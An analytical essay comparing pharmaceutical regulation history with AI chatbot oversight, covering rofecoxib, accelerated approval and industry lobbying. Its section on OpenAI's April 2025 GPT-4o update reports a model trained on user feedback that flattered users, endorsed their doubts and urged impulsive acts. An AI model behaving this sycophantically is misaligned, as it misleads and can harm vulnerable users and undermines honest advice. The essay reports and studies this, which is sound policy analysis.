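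Those deaths were a diffuse harm, and no family could confidently have blamed the FDA for any one of them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had often investigated it for approving drugs but never, as far as he could find, for failing to approve one. Officials who expect blame for approving a bad drug, but not for failing to approve a good one, will tend to approve too few.

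In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to estimate what the 1962 amendments had cost patients. He used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. They actually introduced less than half that number, about 16 a year, compared with about 40 a year before 1962. He valued the missing drugs at what patients would have been willing to pay for them above their price. He then subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He thought this saving was small, partly because sales of new drugs before 1962 had held up after doctors tried them. He concluded that the amendments had cost patients the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

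Critics had two good objections. First, the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, then factors specific to America, including the amendments, only halved it. Second, steady sales don't show that a drug works. The expert panels that reviewed older drugs after 1966 found many popular ones unproven. If the efficacy rule mostly kept useless drugs off the market, patients lost much less than Peltzman thought. Drugs were delayed, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm this caused.

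### AIDS and accelerated approval

People harmed by delays in drug approval usually can't identify themselves, but in the 1980s people with AIDS could. The disease killed nearly everyone who had it, usually within a few years, and there was no treatment. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT early, after 19 patients on placebo and one on the drug had died. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, within four months of the application. Activists wanted the same speed for other drugs, and on October 11, 1988, more than a thousand people organised by the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland.

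Their argument fits the calculation for choosing between two errors. A patient who will probably die within two years loses little by taking a drug that doesn't work, but probably won't survive a two-year wait for one that does, so it makes sense to accept a drug on weak evidence. Later that month the FDA announced a faster procedure for life-threatening illnesses, and in 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint (a measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit). The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail.

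A surrogate can mislead. The Concorde trial tested, in more than 1,700 people, whether patients should start AZT before they had symptoms. Those who started early had more of the immune cells that HIV destroys, but they were no more likely to be alive after three years. In 1994 some of the same activists, by then in the Treatment Action Group, asked the FDA not to give accelerated approval to a new drug, saquinavir, before a large trial. The FDA approved it in late 1995, then took 42 days to approve a related drug, indinavir. Combinations that included these drugs worked extremely well, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

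The later record of accelerated approval is mixed. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed a clinical benefit for 20 of them. The FDA can also take years to withdraw a drug that fails its confirmatory trial. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a larger trial found that 11% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, about the same as on placebo. The manufacturer contested the drug's removal, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. Congress has allowed the agency to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

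### Approvals close to a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return the agency promised to decide on most applications by fixed deadlines, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found in 2008 that FDA approvals had begun to bunch in the last two months before a deadline. Companies or regulators later withdrew these drugs for safety reasons more often than drugs approved at other times. The odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high, but there were so few withdrawals that the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff found errors in the data and argued that the pattern disappeared once they were corrected. Carpenter's team made corrections and maintained that the pattern remained, and a 2012 study by Carpenter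 and others again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before a deadline. Reviewers under pressure may overlook problems, but the drugs still undecided near a deadline are also likely to be the difficult ones, which would cause more safety problems however long reviewers studied them.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs, and that drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale, so a harm too diffuse for regulators to find counts as zero.

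How long to test a product depends on how quickly regulators can find and reverse a mistake. Suppose that nine out of ten new drugs would each prevent 100 deaths a year, the tenth would cause 500, and another year of tests would identify the bad one. Delaying all ten for that year would lead to 900 deaths that the good drugs would have prevented. The tests would prevent 5,000 deaths if the bad drug would otherwise stay on sale for ten years, the median for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, but at most 500 if regulators would remove it within a year, which is too few to justify the delay.

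### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

AI companies can reverse a mistake within days if they notice it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by the next day everyone had it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

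Users complained at once that the new version of ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The new version also endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

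The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write many answers, scores them with several reward signals (measures of whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and so on), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

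Several checks before release could have caught this.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious people | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Users liked it and were more likely to return each day |
| Conversations with expert staff | Some felt that the model was slightly "off" |
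| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and has since called this "the wrong call". An opioid would do very well in a trial that recorded only whether patients liked it and took it again, and OpenAI's A/B test had the same flaw.

Sycophancy was a known danger, unlike the birth defects from thalidomide. OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy in its models, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI's account and the reporters' otherwise agree closely.

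### The flattery that remained

OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also too flattering. Altman wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had this fault, but the March update had improved the model's maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In March, Altman and other executives got strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study, carried out the previous autumn, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and nothing happened for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's investigators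 were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence, but not yet for signs of distress.

OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering default model, on August 7. In early tests on live conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Some customers missed the old model's warmth, so OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts on February 13, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

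| Stage | Extreme flattery in the April update | Milder flattery in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | A day or so | Unclear, but executives had odd emails by March 2025 |
| Report to accepted signal | About two days | About a month |
| Signal to action | Hours | More than three months, until GPT-5 |
| Action to changed use | About a day | Another six months for people who kept GPT-4o |

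The company, the model and the technical means of replacing it were the same in both columns. The main difference was that anybody could see the April version was ridiculous, while the earlier one seemed pleasant to most people. Grünenthal likewise responded far faster to birth defects than to tingling feet. It is hard to judge how much harm the slower response caused. The harms reported to the Human Line Project cluster in those months, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but neither count shows how many would have become ill anyway.

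### Models that change faster than studies finish

Rofecoxib tablets contained the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so a study of old prescriptions applied to new ones. OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's models in less than five years, so a study of an old model may not apply to the current one.

| Model | Period in ChatGPT | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 to February 2026 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 to February 2026 | 6 months |
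| GPT-5.3 Instant, as the default | March 3 to May 5, 2026 | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 5 to October 14, 2026 | 5 months |

Even these periods overstate how long a model stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, from three to eleven weeks apart. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that OpenAI revised that model after about three weeks, and that the company's research lead named sycophancy among the improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that an update on October 3, 2025 reduced GPT-5's poor replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. A study of GPT-5 that ran throughout that autumn would therefore have covered two rather different products.

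The same model name may refer to different versions on the same day. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records an update on October 29, 2026 that made GPT-6 less flattering for people on free and cheaper plans but left the main model on the more expensive plans unchanged. If a psychiatrist writes only "patient uses GPT-6" in the notes, they don't show which version the patient used.

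Models can be replaced before research on them is finished. An eight-week experiment that began on the day GPT-5.3 Instant arrived would have left only a week for analysis before the model was replaced. Morrin and colleagues published their reports of harm in September 2026, more than a year after most of the harms began and seven months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts. Outside researchers can sometimes still use an old model through OpenAI's paid service for software developers, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists August 10, 2026 as the date for removing the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 from that service too.

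A finding about a retired model can still be useful. If people describe their symptoms badly to one chatbot, they will probably describe them badly to the next. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested flattered people more than other people do, which suggests that the cause is in how companies generally train models. The FDA made a similar inference when it warned about all beta-blockers because of a danger in one. Reassuring results are less likely to hold for later models. A study showing that GPT-5 did not make anyone's delusions worse would be weak evidence about GPT-6, because a single change to the reward signals might bring the problem back.

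### What usage records could show within days

AI companies get evidence much sooner than drug regulators. The FDA waits for insurance claims to accumulate, while OpenAI has a same-day record of what its chatbot told people. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

OpenAI could have checked the April update for flattery in the same way. If 5% of the old version's replies were sycophantic and 10% of the new version's were, samples of 1,000 replies from each would contain about 50 and 100 sycophantic replies. Chance would typically move that gap by only about 12. ChatGPT produces that many replies in well under a minute, and another AI model can grade them. OpenAI ran this kind of test on GPT-5 a few months later. By October 2026, its pre-release tests also included mental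 health benchmarks and cases that users had flagged, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

For faults in what a chatbot writes, the records therefore matter more than the turnover. A company that knows what to look for can find such a fault in days, well before outside researchers have recruited any volunteers. But the company has to choose to look, and almost nobody else can check. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company will disclose unexpected behaviour in its models, but the scheme is voluntary.

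Harm that happens after the conversation is harder to trace. If a reassuring answer delays a diagnosis, the company has a record of the answer that evening. A hospital records the late diagnosis perhaps a year later, after the company has replaced the model twice, and nobody compares the two sets of records.

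## How industries have resisted and shaped regulation

A company usually learns about a problem with its product before the regulator does, and it can use that time to slow the regulator down. Resistance is anything a company does to prevent, weaken or delay a restriction on what it sells. A company may withhold data, dispute that its product caused the harm, lobby against a bill or get it rewritten, or sue the regulator. Companies also support rules that suit them, which can have much the same effect as resistance. Of these tactics, only withholding data is objectionable in itself, since a company that uses any of the others may be right.

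### The heart attacks missing from VIGOR

Merck's handling of rofecoxib is the best-documented example, because lawsuits forced the company to hand over internal documents. Several of the researchers who published analyses of those documents had worked for people suing Merck, so the company's replies deserve attention too.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR trial in November 2000. Five years later, its editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking rofecoxib.

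| | Without the three | With the three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks on rofecoxib | 17 | 20 |
| Heart attacks on naproxen | 4 | 4 |
| Relative risk, all patients | 4.25 | 5.00 |
| Relative risk, patients with no medical reason to take aspirin | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The last row matters because the paper had suggested that the extra risk was confined to patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Doctors could have concluded that everybody else was safe. Both intervals in that row include 1, so the trial could neither show nor rule out a danger to the other patients.

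Merck (2005) replied that the paper accurately described the results up to a cut-off date chosen in advance, and that the three heart attacks came later. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for the company, added in a letter answering Krumholz, Ross and colleagues' *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, and that the journal's editor had admitted under oath that he knew of them by that August. The editors agree that they knew in 2001, but say they had assumed the authors learned of the heart attacks too late to include them. A memorandum of July 5, 2000 showed that at least two authors had known four and a half months before publication.

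The omission mainly misled doctors about which patients were at risk, and it hid less of the overall danger than people often suppose. The longer count includes more heart attacks but also more time on the drug, so the rate of heart attacks on rofecoxib hardly changes, from 7.3 to 7.4 per 1,000 patients a year.

### Two counts of the same deaths

Merck's trials in Alzheimer's disease are harder to defend. The company gave rofecoxib or a placebo to people who had the disease or had mild memory problems and might develop it. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) compared what Merck knew about deaths in two of these trials with what it told the FDA. Kronmal had examined the documents they used for a lawyer suing Merck.

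In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted deaths by intention to treat, which keeps patients assigned to rofecoxib in the rofecoxib group even after they stop taking it. In July the company sent the FDA a different count.

| | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 | 12 |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 | 17 |

For the trial in people with mild memory problems, the July report apparently left out anyone who had died more than 14 days after stopping treatment. This lowered the count of rofecoxib deaths from 21 to 15 and left the placebo count at 9. For the other trial, the report instead included deaths for three months after the trial ended, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. Each method has its defenders, but both changes narrowed the gap in deaths between rofecoxib and placebo.

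Both counts total 46 deaths, in patient groups of almost equal size. If rofecoxib had no effect on mortality, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 17 about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 34 to 12 about one time in 600.

The FDA noticed an excess of deaths even in the July figures, and in December 2001 it asked whether continuing the unfinished trial was ethical. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". A month earlier, slides for an internal meeting had shown significantly more deaths on rofecoxib across three Alzheimer's trials, whichever way the company counted. The unfinished trial had no independent safety monitoring board, and Merck did not tell the hospitals' ethics committees. The trial ran for about two more years, during which 20 more people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 more in the placebo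 group.

Peter Kim, the head of Merck's laboratories, said the charges were "false, misleading or lack context" and that the FDA had received complete mortality data, according to American Medical News' *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008). The claim about the mortality data may be literally true, since Psaty and Kronmal say that Merck sent the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis. Merck could also fairly question what the final data mean, because eleven people in the rofecoxib group and one in the placebo group died more than 48 weeks after they stopped taking their pills, and it isn't obvious how a drug could kill someone so long afterwards. But Merck could have shared the April analysis with the FDA and made that argument then.

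Outside scientists weren't much of a check on Merck. Jeffrey Lisse was the first author of a paper that omitted some of the deaths in another rofecoxib trial. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) quotes him as saying that Merck wrote the first version and that he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me". Merck maintains that its outside authors were closely involved.

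GlaxoSmithKline, like Merck, held back trial results. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, 2011) describes how New York State sued the company in 2004 over an antidepressant, and how the settlement required it to post its trial results online. Researchers used those results to examine the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone. They found 42 relevant trials, 27 of them unpublished, and calculated that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA later decided that the risk was no higher than with other diabetes drugs and lifted most of its restrictions. Rosiglitazone may have been fairly safe all along, but doctors could not judge this for years. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data on the drug.

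### Disputing the cause

Merck publicly kept to its theory that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. When the FDA sent it a warning letter in September 2001, the company replied that the trial "falsely inflated" the risk (Josefson, 2001, *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib*).

Merck had some independent support, since the FDA says that about 5,000 people took rofecoxib in the trials before approval and that these showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. The agency objected to how certain Merck had sounded, because its sales representatives had been presenting the naproxen theory, a guess, as the explanation. California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads* quotes the agency's letter as saying that the situation was "not at all clear" and that no adequate studies supported the theory.

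When a harm is diffuse, a company can nearly always find another explanation for it, and raising one takes little effort. In 2011 Merck paid $950 million to settle federal and state claims over its marketing of rofecoxib. That was less than two thirds of the drug's retail sales in 2000 alone, which Worst Pills, Best Pills puts at over $1.5 billion. Merck's guilty plea covered only its promotion of rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. The civil part of the settlement covered the allegedly misleading statements about heart safety, and in it Merck admitted no wrongdoing (company response carried by Medical Xpress, 2011).

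### What the drug makers removed from the 1962 bill

Senator Kefauver's original bill would have forced drug patent owners to license their patents to competitors after three years in return for royalties, as MDedge explains. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association opposed this requirement and much else.

Witnesses for the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association argued against the efficacy rule at a House hearing in June 1962, in testimony collected by the Cry Wolf Project. Theodore Klumpp, a former FDA medical director who sat on the association's board, said it should be enough that "responsible and qualified clinicians" had found that a drug worked. He compared a central authority that settled medical disagreements to a totalitarian system. Eugene Beesley, the board's chairman, warned that people could die while waiting for a useful drug.

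The delay in approving beta-blockers later showed that Beesley's argument had some merit. Klumpp's standard looks much worse in hindsight, because the expert panels later found many older drugs unproven.

The association did its most effective work in private. On June 8, 1962, its lawyers met Senate staff and health department officials without Kefauver's knowledge, and together they rewrote the bill. The administration had never made the bill a priority. Wilbur Cohen, who handled the department's legislation, said in an interview for the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that the patent question was "problem number 37" in 1961. Thalidomide later revived the bill, but without the compulsory licences, and Tobbell concludes in *Allied Against Reform* that the law left the industry's prices and profits unchanged.

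### Upjohn and Panalba

Upjohn made an argument similar to Klumpp's in court a few years later. Its antibiotic Panalba combined tetracycline with a second drug, novobiocin, and brought in about $18 million a year. A National Academy of Sciences panel found no evidence that the combination worked better than tetracycline alone. Novobiocin also caused allergic reactions in up to a fifth of patients and had been linked to several deaths. FDA inspectors found old studies in the company's files suggesting that the combination was worse than tetracycline alone.

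The FDA announced in December 1968 that it meant to take Upjohn's drug Panalba off the market. Upjohn asked for a hearing, went to its congressman and then to the courts, and argued that years of successful use by thousands of doctors showed that the drug worked. A federal judge initially stopped the FDA from acting. In February 1970 an appeals court ruled that commercial success and doctors' approval were not substantial evidence, and that the FDA did not owe a hearing to a company with no proper studies to discuss. Panalba left the market the next month.

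The lawsuit badly weakened the industry's legal position, since the FDA could now remove other unproven drugs without years of hearings. Upjohn may still have benefited financially. At the earlier rate, the 15 months between the announcement and the withdrawal were worth about $22 million in sales.

Upjohn's directors may not have been unusually callous. To test this, J. Scott Armstrong, a management researcher at the Wharton School, had groups of people play the company's board. Among the groups he gave no special instructions, none withdrew Panalba, and about four in five chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, a decision that almost everyone he asked from outside the role thought irresponsible.

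### Rules that suited the industry

In 1959 Louis Lasagna, a pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins, suggested to the manufacturers' association that companies and universities set up a joint body to advise the government on drugs. Tobbell writes that the association liked the idea but did nothing, because it was not yet very worried about the FDA. After the 1962 law, drug companies were very worried about the agency, and they joined with academic physicians to create the Drug Research Board, within the National Academy of Sciences, to guide officials on drug policy.

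The companies wanted a say in decisions they could no longer prevent. Academic physicians had their own reasons to join, since they depended partly on company money and disliked government interference in medicine. Tobbell argues that the alliance held off further reforms, such as having the government test new drugs itself. But the academy didn't always side with the industry, as its panel's verdict on Panalba shows.

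For years, drug makers also opposed paying fees to fund FDA reviewers, but they supported the fees in 1992, when Congress tied the money to faster reviews. Patients got useful drugs sooner and companies could sell them for longer under patent, so a company's gain from a rule is poor evidence that the public loses.

### Why a company might behave well

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Carpenter (2024) offers an explanation for why drug companies don't resist regulation more. He points out that a company's newest drugs earn the most, partly because their patents have the longest to run. Even a very profitable company therefore depends on approvals it does not yet have, and it will need the regulator to trust its data.

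How strong this incentive is depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that a company would gain G by hiding a harm, and would lose L in delayed or refused approvals if the regulator found out. If q is the probability that the regulator finds out, honesty pays when

q × L > G

If a company gains $1.5 billion by hiding a harm and would lose $2 billion if caught, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of being caught is above 75%. If it would lose $6 billion, the threshold falls to 25%. For a diffuse harm, the chance may be very low, because the regulator can hardly detect the harm without the data the company is hiding.

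Merck fits this pattern well. During those years it was seeking approval for etoricoxib, a successor to rofecoxib, so it had strong reason to want the FDA's trust but also a reason not to volunteer bad news about that kind of drug. The FDA rejected etoricoxib in 2007.

AI companies have even more future products than drug companies, since they replace their models every few months, but in most countries no regulator has to approve the next one. L then comes mostly from damage to a company's reputation, which can lead to lost customers or stricter laws. Two regulatory powers come closer to creating the incentive Carpenter describes. The European Commission has been able to restrict the sale of general-purpose models since August 2026, and a company that wants to sell a chatbot openly as a medical device will need the FDA's approval. Carpenter also notes that regulated companies set up compliance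 departments, whose records make the companies easier to monitor. AI companies have had less reason to set up such departments.

### Money for elections and the fight over state laws

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The fund favours a single national set of AI rules. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

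In Washington, the companies have mainly sought to override state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield companies from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with it. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The December 2025 presidential order was another attempt to override state laws.

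The industry is right that many different state definitions of a chatbot raise costs, especially for small companies. Congress accepted the same reasoning in its 1976 law on medical devices, which overrides state requirements that differ from the federal ones. But for the riskiest devices, that law replaced state rules with FDA approval, whereas the 2025 ban would have put almost nothing in place of the state rules it blocked.

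### California's bills on children's chatbots

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. One became law and requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Late amendments removed a requirement for outside audits. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support, while OpenAI welcomed the result.

The other bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology trade groups campaigned against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on children using these products.

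Newsom's objection was reasonable given that wording. If a company checked 10,000 conversations and found no harmful reply, it could conclude only that the true rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. That would not rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a chatbot with that rate is capable of giving a harmful reply. A bill that set a maximum rate or required particular tests would have avoided the problem.

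Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed the vetoed bill, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 they agreed on a joint version with age checks, parental controls, safety audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. This resembles the drug makers' change of position on fees. OpenAI already had parental controls and was building age checks, so the joint measure would have cost it less than the vetoed bill and imposed similar costs on its competitors. The measure would also have revived the idea of audits.

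### Defences in court

If Character Technologies' free-speech argument succeeds in a later case, it could limit what any legislature can require of a chatbot. Courts have blocked several state laws on children's use of the internet for similar reasons, so the argument can't be dismissed as a delaying tactic.

OpenAI has relied more on disputing causation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. His earlier risk is a serious point, for the same reason that Leonel Garza's existing heart disease was. The point about urging him to seek help is weaker, because people often ignore warnings, as they did with cisapride's label. Whether he broke the terms of use has no bearing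 on what caused his death. The family's lawyers say that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

At least one AI company has sued a state, as Upjohn sued the FDA. In December 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the summary would give away trade secrets. Such claims can be hard for outsiders to judge, but an independent reviewer can check them. Gøtzsche recounts how the European Medicines Agency refused for three years to release trial reports on two slimming drugs, partly to protect commercial interests. The European ombudsman then read the files and found nothing commercially confidential.

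### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has presented itself as the large AI company most willing to accept regulation. It endorsed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, although that law mostly required what the company already did. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

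Under the draft, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This resembles the "imminent hazard" test for suspending a drug at once. The draft seems to have had no equivalent of the easier test for ordinary drug withdrawals, so the government could presumably never block a chatbot that gave slightly bad medical advice to 100 million people.

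The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Companies routinely draft bills for legislators, and a bill that can pass may do more good than a stricter one that can't. Still, the episode is a reason to read a company's specific proposals as well as its general statements about regulation.

### What AI companies have volunteered

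OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, though no law required it to and it must have expected bad publicity. Merck did not volunteer comparable information about the deaths in its Alzheimer's trials. But OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish, and outsiders can't check the figures because they have no access to the conversations.

Companies were under more pressure when they set limits on minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued it. Also in September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November, when it already faced several lawsuits. These changes are still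 substantial, and Character Technologies gave up part of its business.

Access for outside evaluators has grown quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

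Nobody had both an employee's access and the right to publish during Merck's unfinished Alzheimer's trial. Such a person might well have seen the April 2001 analysis. But METR and Apollo mostly study dangerous capabilities and models that deceive people or evade control, so probably nobody is using this kind of access to check whether chatbots give bad advice about chest pain. The AI companies also chose their evaluators, and no law requires them to renew the arrangements.

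### Where the comparison with drug makers fails

The drug industry was largely united in 1962 and spoke through one association. AI companies disagree in public and fund opposing election campaigns, so legislators can hear informed criticism of one company's proposals from another. Drug makers also had the support of the American Medical Association, which shared their dislike of federal control. Its support made the industry's case look like a defence of medicine. Doctors' groups have so far taken the opposite position on AI, telling the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety of their products.

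A more basic difference is what the companies know. Merck had randomised trials with death counts for each group, and the law required it to report on safety. No document made public so far shows that an AI company measured a rise in illness or death caused by its chatbot's advice and kept quiet about it. Perhaps no company has made such a measurement, since no rule requires one and a bad result would help anyone who sued. Any such measurement may stay secret for a long time. Merck's internal analyses became public because thousands of people sued and some cases reached a jury, whereas Character Technologies settled with Megan Garcia before its documents could be shown to a jury at trial.

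## Whether AI advice could be approved before release like a drug

If the law required approval before release, an AI company would have to measure the effects of its AI's advice before offering it. The lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested a similar system, "an FDA for algorithms," in 2017. In 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, though he was thinking of dangers such as a model that can copy itself, not bad medical advice. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026).

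Applied to AI advice, the argument has five premises.

1. Without approval, people would discover serious harms too late.
2. Tests before release can reveal those harms.
3. A chatbot is a stable enough product for a regulator to approve.
4. Approval would prevent more harm than the delay would cause.
5. The law allows a government to require it.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others, the whole argument has only about a one in three chance of being sound. But several of the premises are true of some advice and false of the rest, so a narrower version of the argument may be sound even if the general one is not.

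### How late the harms would come to light

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contains the best case for acting early. American regulators mostly deal with AI after journalists, researchers or whistleblowers have exposed a problem. By then the harm has happened, and redress tends to go to people who can attract attention. A rich company can treat a fine as a running cost, but without approval it would have nothing to sell. The FDA itself has much less power over a drug once it is on the market.

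Chatbots also reach people much faster than drugs do. About 80 million people took rofecoxib over five years, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, rolled out in about a day to a product with 500 million weekly users. If a new model gave bad advice to one in 10,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week, it would mislead 30,000 people in its first week.

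OpenAI withdrew that update within days, without a regulator, but other faults may be harder to notice. As Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, the flattery affected nearly everybody and produced replies that were funny or alarming enough to post online. Reports of a fault that affects only a few users, or makes for a dull post, may never spread. The milder flattery in earlier versions of GPT-4o lasted for months.

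So the first premise is probably true of diffuse harms, which people would discover late or never. But this makes the second premise harder to believe, because a few thousand testers probably won't notice a harm that a billion users can't.

### What tests before release can find

Suppose that a chatbot's advice raises by 10% the rate of an outcome that otherwise happens to 1 person in 1,000 each year, such as an emergency admission that earlier treatment would have prevented. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% level of significance, when the number of people in each group is:

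n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

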